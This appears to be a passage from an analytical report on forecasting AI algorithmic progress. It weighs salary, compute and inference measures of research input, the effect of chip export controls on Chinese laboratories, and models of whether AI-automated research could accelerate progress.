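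So far, money has been less of an obstacle than many people expected. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt financing for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders accepted the risk partly because Google and Broadcom, which benefit from the project, promised to cover some of any losses. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

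World spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's compute, they can keep increasing their compute 4× a year only if that spending more than doubles annually. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Compute growth at the leading laboratories therefore seems likely to slow within a few years, though the timing is uncertain.

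How badly a salary-only forecast fails depends on the cause of the slowdown. If investors lose confidence, laboratories will probably cut both hiring and chip orders, so the forecast will at least move in the right direction. But if power or chips run short while funding is plentiful, laboratories may spend the money they can't use for compute on hiring more people. A salary-only model would then predict faster progress just as progress slowed.

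### What limits on chips would slow

Governments restrict access to chips to slow down a rival or to limit who can get dangerous AI systems. If algorithmic progress depends on research compute, these restrictions slow both the growth of training compute and the improvement of algorithms. If it depends on researchers, the restrictions slow only the growth of training compute, and a government that wants to affect algorithms has to consider where researchers work and which ideas they publish.

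A commenter on the forum post *Revisiting algorithmic progress* guesses that permanently banning training runs above the current size would at most double the time until advanced AI. In the worked example, if training compute stopped growing and efficiency still tripled every year, a distant milestone would take about 2.3 times as long, close to the commenter's guess. But if research compute also stopped growing, efficiency would eventually grow only 1.4× a year, and effective compute would take almost seven times as long to grow by the same amount. In this example, limiting a laboratory's chips therefore causes a much longer delay than limiting the size of individual runs.

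*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that researchers could make algorithmic progress with little compute. Barnett listed 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pre-training, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible with no more total compute than GPT-2's training used, or on no more than eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing some of these took many chips for a short time. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably won't slow it in rival countries.

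That conclusion goes further than the data support. Losing half of the 36 innovations would reduce efficiency growth from 3× a year to about 1.7×, a large slowdown, if all were equally valuable, but they were not. The transformer would have fit within either limit, while DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which trained 400 models, almost certainly would not have. Barnett also acknowledges that published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so some of the excluded innovations might have appeared anyway.

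Past compute requirements may also understate future ones. Barnett finds that, among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount rose about 2.5× a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 operations and 1,000 H100s. Compute limits that would have done little harm to progress in 2020 could then prevent most new work.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that if algorithmic breakthroughs or new data replace larger training runs as the main route to progress, restrictions on chips will be useless. This holds only if researchers can find the breakthroughs without many chips. Experiments and other development already take most R&D compute, so chips would still matter if training runs stopped growing.

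Part of the case for chip controls is practical. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares advanced chips to enriched uranium because both are physical goods with complicated supply chains, whereas ideas and data are hard to confine. This is a good reason to target chips if a government wants controls, but it doesn't show how much the controls slow algorithmic progress. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists that among its open research questions.

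China comes closest to a real test. Its companies match or beat American ones in engineering talent and access to energy, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, but the country is at least ten years behind in making the best chips. The United States began restricting chip exports in 2022. Yet Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Chinese models were only about six months behind before the latest rules. At first sight, this suggests that talent can make up for most of the disadvantage.

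But Chinese laboratories had more foreign compute than the rules implied. The same article cites an estimate that remote access to data centres abroad provided nearly a quarter of China's AI compute, and smuggled chips another fifth. Chinese developers could also read American research, and American companies accuse some of them of training on the outputs of American models (distillation) without permission. Moonshot, one of the accused companies, attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to changes in architecture and denies that they came from distillation.

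In November 2026, the US began requiring licences for certain overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's next flagship model is already late and that, according to a source, the rule could delay it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's work said that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year without overseas compute. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

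These delays show that flagship models need compute, which both sides accept, but they don't yet show that Chinese researchers are finding fewer improvements. An analyst quoted by VOA expects the rule to affect mainly large pre-training runs, and efforts to stop distillation to affect the smaller updates between them. Since both pressures arrived at about the same time, even a clear slowdown would be hard to attribute to either one. Tracking how much training compute Chinese and American developers need to reach the same capability would be more informative.

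A one-time loss of chips also has a different effect from slower growth in compute. Suppose a country loses a quarter of both its research and training compute, and its compute then grows 4× a year as before. In the worked example, effective compute ends up about two months behind where it would have been. If labour alone produced algorithms, the delay would be about six weeks. The two views give very different forecasts only when a restriction slows compute growth for years, or when a laboratory loses most of its chips. Smaller Chinese companies that relied on renting compute abroad may be in that position, while Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of chips.

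Published research makes restrictions on compute less effective. A laboratory with few chips can adopt a method that someone else discovered on a large cluster, so its algorithmic efficiency depends partly on other people's research compute. If leading companies keep more of their methods secret, a country under these restrictions will have to rely more on its own experiments.

Restrictions on chips may eventually affect research labour too. A Shanghai investor quoted in the Hindustan Times article on the new controls worries that China's best engineers will change jobs or leave the country if they can't get chips. A model that treats the number of researchers as independent of compute would leave out this effect.

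## What does a salary measure miss once AI systems do research?

Compute can also do research work itself. When an AI system writes the code for an experiment, the laboratory pays for inference compute instead of a researcher's time, so the cost of that work no longer appears in salaries.

Suppose a laboratory pays 100 researchers $1 million each per year. They spend half their time writing code and half on other work, such as choosing what to test and interpreting results, and each hour of one kind of work needs an hour of the other. The next year, an AI system writes all the code for $10 million of inference compute. The researchers spend all their time on the other work and do twice as much of it, and the AI system writes enough code to match. Research work has doubled from 100 researcher-years to the equivalent of 200, but the wage bill is still $100 million.

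A forecaster who measures input by salaries would see no growth. If there was any progress that year, r, the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of input, would be infinite. Adding the inference bill to salaries and dividing the total by one researcher's annual pay gives only 110 researcher-years, because in this example AI work costs a tenth as much as human work. If the laboratory had instead dismissed half its staff and kept its output constant, research input measured by salaries would have halved.

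Even a measure of inference spending can miss growth in the work AI systems do. If better algorithms halve the compute an AI system needs to write the same code, the laboratory gets twice as much code for the same money.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* avoids these problems by measuring what people and AI systems achieve together. If they make as much progress in a month as 1,000 people would have made without AI, their output is 1,000 worker equivalents. Davidson doesn't try to separate their contributions, since people and AI systems make each other more productive until AI can do everything. The unit is good in principle, but nobody can observe how many people the work would have taken without AI.

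AI work could also become very cheap. Davidson calculates that running a system with the computing power of a human brain would cost about $10 an hour, or $20,000 for a 2,000-hour working year. The brain's computing power is only a rough guide to what an AI researcher will need, but if the cost is anywhere near that, a small amount spent on inference could buy more research than a large amount spent on wages.

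### The threshold for software-only acceleration

Davidson's equation for human research is E = L. For a time when AI does all the research, his second equation sets research input equal to the effective compute that runs AI researchers. If N is the physical compute used for this, then:

E = A · N

The equation assumes that any gain in algorithmic efficiency lets each chip do proportionally more research. If a laboratory doubles A on the same chips, it doubles its research input, which helps it raise A again. Progress speeds up if this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

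Like the equation for human research, this one leaves out experiments. To include them, we can replace labour in the Cobb-Douglas form with A · N:

E = K^γ · (A · N)^(1−γ)

If the laboratory buys no more chips, K and N are constant and E grows in proportion to A^(1−γ). In the idea production function, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ · A^(−β), so it is now proportional to:

A^(λ(1−γ) − β)

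The growth rate rises as A rises only if the exponent is positive, which requires λ(1−γ) to be greater than β. Dividing both sides by β, and remembering that r = λ/β, gives the condition:

r(1−γ) > 1

In the worked example, this return to labour is 2.34 if the model counts only salaries. If the model includes both inputs, with γ set to 0.4, the return is only 0.79, which is below the threshold. Each tenfold rise in A makes the growth rate 3.7 times as high in the salary-only model, but 31% lower in the model with both inputs.

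These figures assume that research labour, after the parallelisation penalty, grows in proportion to A. This assumption is reasonable if better algorithms make AI researchers think faster. If better algorithms only allow more copies to run in parallel, the penalty applies and the two figures fall to about 1.6 and 0.55.

Faster growth in efficiency would raise r(1−γ), but perhaps not enough. Ho guesses that efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. Even at that rate, r(1−γ) would be only 0.90 if γ were 0.6, a value of γ near the bottom of the range that laboratory budgets suggest.

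Automation can speed up progress substantially even below the threshold. Suppose AI suddenly gives the laboratory in the example 100 times as much research labour. With γ at 0.4, progress becomes 16 times as fast. It then slows down, but it is still five times as fast as before automation once efficiency has risen a thousandfold. The threshold only determines whether progress keeps speeding up after the initial jump.

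Whitfill and Wu's more general formula gives the condition for other elasticities of substitution. Here too, chips are fixed and labour grows in proportion to A.

| How labour and compute combine | When progress keeps speeding up |
|---|---|
| Complements (σ below 1) | never, whatever the value of r |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | if r(1−γ) is above 1 |
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | if r is above 1 |

If labour and compute are complements, labour's share of research input shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so each further increase in labour helps less. If they are substitutes, labour's share grows towards one, and eventually only r matters. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, 2.58 and −0.10, therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether compute will stop the acceleration.

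Progress can speed up for a while even when labour and compute are complements. If r is 1.68, γ starts at 0.2 and σ is 0.5, the return to labour starts at 1.35, above the threshold of 1, and drops below it once labour has grown 2.7-fold. When they are substitutes, acceleration may start late. If r is 1.08, γ starts at 0.6 and σ is 2, the return to labour starts at 0.43 and passes 1 only after labour has grown about 350-fold.

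### How much progress in a year?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what happens after AI takes over all the research at an AI company. Forethought assumes that 30 AI systems replace each researcher and that every system is as capable as the person but thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. Compute stays fixed, AI labour grows in proportion to the level of software, and labour and experiments combine in the Cobb-Douglas form with γ = 0.5.

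The simulation starts with a jump in the speed of progress. With λ at 0.6, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of 15. Five AI researchers surveyed about the same scenario gave estimates that imply software progress 10 or 28 times as fast, depending on how Forethought asked the question. Forethought uses a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements. With γ at 0.7, the same formula would give 5.

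What happens next depends on r(1−γ). Forethought starts from data on computer vision and adjusts the estimate in several steps:

| Adjustment | Running estimate |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
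| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves | 1.2 |

The final figure is just above the threshold, and several of the steps are guesses. The adjustment for experiments seems too small if γ is 0.5. If research compute and the number of researchers grew equally fast, labour accounts for only half the historical return, so the estimate should fall from 4 to 2. The remaining steps then give 0.79 instead of 1.2. If compute grew faster, the final figure would be lower still.

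Forethought makes a smaller correction because it thinks the most important experiments are those near the size of the largest models, and growth in compute has not increased their number. This is reasonable, but it makes the Cobb-Douglas form harder to defend. If researchers can't do without large experiments, labour and compute are complements, and fixed hardware will eventually slow progress.

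The simulation also includes a ceiling on how good software can get, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above its level when AI takes over research. Forethought estimates this range by comparing AI training with human learning and then guessing how much better than human learning an ideal method could be. The return to labour falls steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling. With the median values, it starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, measured in doublings.

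Forethought runs its simulation many times, drawing the main parameters at random from wide ranges. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of AI progress happen in one year, and in about 20% at least ten years do. A "year of progress" means the combined progress from compute and software in a year at the recent pace. Forethought attributes half of that to software, so three years of progress from software alone require six years' worth of software gains at the recent pace.

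These percentages depend on the range for the return to labour, which is 0.4 to 3.6. If γ were 0.7 and the other median values stayed the same, the return would be 0.72, so progress would be fastest at the start. The simulation also assumes that nobody pauses to check safety or to work out what the AI systems have done.

### Fifteen per cent per point

Forethought's analysis starts after research is fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI systems, which do only part of the research, already help enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own. Their model has two feedback loops. Past discoveries affect how hard the next ones are to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find further improvements to algorithms.

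They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Progress speeds itself up if:

r · p · c > 1

Here p is the proportional gain in research input from one extra point on the index, and c is the number of points gained when the logarithm of A rises by 1. Epoch AI's data on compute and capability suggest that c is about 6.5, if better algorithms raise scores as much as an equal increase in training compute. Since Cunningham and colleagues take r to be 1, p must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

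A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r at 1, those 4.5 points must double research input to produce the next doubling of efficiency. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive to meet that requirement.

To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding tool, Claude Code. The scores differ by 16 points. Studies from early 2025 found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering, and one found that it slowed experienced developers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If productivity rose fourfold over 16 points, each point raised it by about 9%.

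This is below 15%, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration. They think the fourfold figure is too high, and it comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. The figure also describes only people's own work, which is one part of research input. With γ at 0.6, quadrupling labour would raise research input by a factor of 1.74, or 3.5% per point. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even the higher figure gives only about 4% per point before any correction for experiments.

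The threshold is just as uncertain. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year and research input threefold, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then exceed it, but the 3.5% estimate would not. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. Moving from one early language model to the next barely helped researchers, while recent models do some of their work.

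Another way to estimate p is to use spending on inference. A 2023 Epoch AI study suggests that one extra point on the index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more inference compute. Multiplying this percentage by inference's share of research spending gives p. For p to reach 15%, inference would have to take up about half the research budget if the 30% figure is right. With the 15% figure, p would fall slightly short even if a laboratory spent its whole budget on inference. Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures for inference's share, but they think it is still low compared with pay and experiments.

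The feedback could also be strong for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. Making it infinitely efficient would only double the overall efficiency, because the other process would still use as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster on a chip. Code that already achieves half the chip's possible performance can become at most twice as fast.

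They also describe a feedback loop in which revenue pays for more chips. This might let a laboratory sustain an acceleration that it could not sustain on fixed hardware, but the loop is slower because data centres take years to build.

### Cheaper AI workers and more capable ones

A single capability score doesn't distinguish between making AI cheaper and making it able to do more research tasks, which affect automated research differently. In the laboratory with 100 researchers, AI can write code, which is half the work, but do nothing else. Making it cheaper soon stops helping because people still have to do the other half. AI that could do every task would help only if there were enough compute to run many AI workers. If the chips can run only the equivalent of 100 people, total labour can never exceed the equivalent of 200 people.

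Tadepalli's model of AI research separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is the amount of work a chip can do on tasks that AI has mastered, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI has mastered. In the model, software progress keeps speeding up only if both improve fast enough.

Each has its own return, with a threshold of 1. The return for efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli measures efficiency by how much less inference compute a model needs to do the same work, since that determines how many AI workers the chips can run. The evidence is thin, so he gives half the weight to a study of falling inference prices and the rest to three studies of training, which yields growth of 0.92 a year (in natural logarithms). He measures research input by staff numbers, which have grown by 0.86 a year, so the return is 1.07. Using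 only the study of inference prices would give a return of 1.36.

Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon and assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than the horizon and none that is longer. He estimates how much work that covers from the time people took on 96 of METR's test tasks. Among the longer tasks, the share of working hours above the horizon falls by about 60% each time the horizon doubles. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to compute. With an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, the return to capability is 3.45.

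Efficiency therefore seems to be the tighter limit. When Tadepalli draws the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns are above 1 in 49% of draws, and efficiency has the lower return in 80%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of runaway progress. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

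The calibration has some of the weaknesses of a salary model because it counts only staff as research input and leaves out experiments. An appendix gives an alternative growth rate of 1.15 a year for research input, with compute making up two thirds of research spending. Using this rate lowers the return to efficiency to 0.80. If the compute for experiments then stays fixed and combines with labour in the Cobb-Douglas form, only a third of that return remains, or about 0.26. The return to capability falls to about 0.86, and neither return passes the threshold.

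The model could be too pessimistic in other ways. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at a task it can already do. It assumes some tasks always remain for people, so it can't describe fully automated research. Time horizons may also be a poor guide to what AI can do in a laboratory, since METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real research.

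### How much research AI already does

Anthropic has tried to measure the automated share of research directly. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Favaro and Wright sort the company's work on new models into 378 kinds of task, weight each by the staff time it takes, and rate how far AI has automated it. They have published only the totals, as Tadepalli notes, so outsiders can't check individual tasks.

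The share of research tasks that AI does also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. In Tadepalli's model, if AI did a quarter of the tasks without help, research capacity would grow by a factor of at most about 2.1, even with unlimited compute to run the AI, because people would still have to do the other three quarters.

A count of researchers would show almost none of the rapid growth in OpenAI's use of inference compute for research. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. If total research compute was also growing, the amount used for coding grew more than 100-fold.

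The output figures are harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But AI may write longer code than a person would, or make it worthwhile to write minor tools that nobody would have written before. Code for an experiment also produces no discovery until someone runs it, and a team that writes eight times as many experiments can't run them all on the same chips. Even if research labour did rise eightfold, research input would rise only 2.3-fold with γ at 0.6 and fixed compute.

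Choosing better experiments would save compute, so evidence about judgement may matter more. When Anthropic compared the research decisions of people and AI, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. But choosing between options in a test is easier than deciding what a laboratory should work on next.

METR's experiment with the nanoGPT speedrun measures actual improvements to an algorithm. AI agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding more as they spent more. A dollar of inference can therefore buy more research than a dollar of salary at first, but much less later. The speedrun is a narrow test, but its results are easy to check, which should suit AI well.

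### Three inputs with three prices

A better measure of research input would count pay, compute for experiments and inference compute for research separately. Cunningham and colleagues add up the growth rates of the three quantities, weighting each by its share of spending. If s stands for a share of spending and g for a growth rate:

g_E = s_L · g_L + s_K · g_K + s_N · g_N

Spending shares are the right weights for the inputs only if the laboratory divides its budget efficiently. Converting spending into quantities requires a separate price for each input.

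The following example uses illustrative figures for a laboratory with a $1 billion research budget. "AI research work" means completed work of a fixed quality. Its price falls faster than the price of chips because better models do more with each chip.

| Input | Spending in year 1 | Spending in year 2 | Change in price | Growth in quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human research labour | $400 million | $440 million | +10% | none |
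| Compute for experiments | $550 million | $770 million | −30% | 2× |
| AI research work | $50 million | $200 million | −75% | 16× |

The wage bill, corrected for higher pay, shows no growth in research input. Dividing the whole budget by pay gives growth of 1.28×. Using three separate prices, and averaging each input's share over the two years, gives 1.9×. If efficiency tripled over the year, r is 1.7 based on the 1.9× figure, while dividing the budget by pay would give 4.4.

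The price of AI work is the hardest to measure. A price per chip-hour misses improvements in the models, and a price per word of output makes a verbose model look productive. The best measure would be the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to the same standard each year, including failed attempts. Cunningham and colleagues instead count inference compute and put improvements in the models into a separate capability term. Either method works, but combining them would count the same improvement twice.

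Shares of spending are also less reliable when a laboratory's use of AI is changing this fast. If coding's share of research compute can grow 100-fold in six months, managers probably hadn't found the best division of the budget at the start, and may not have found it yet. Averaging the shares over two years smooths out some of the change, but the result still depends on the method. Research input in the example grows 1.7× with only the first year's shares and 2.2× with only the second year's.

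Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories for figures that outsiders lack: total research spending, a price index, and how each laboratory divides its spending between staff, data, experiments and inference. They want staff numbers split by seniority and between researchers and engineers. Publishing the training compute of models released since 2024 would improve estimates of algorithmic progress. Laboratories could also report the share of technical advances that came from AI. To measure p, they could give randomly chosen researchers access to a more capable model and compare their progress with that of other researchers.
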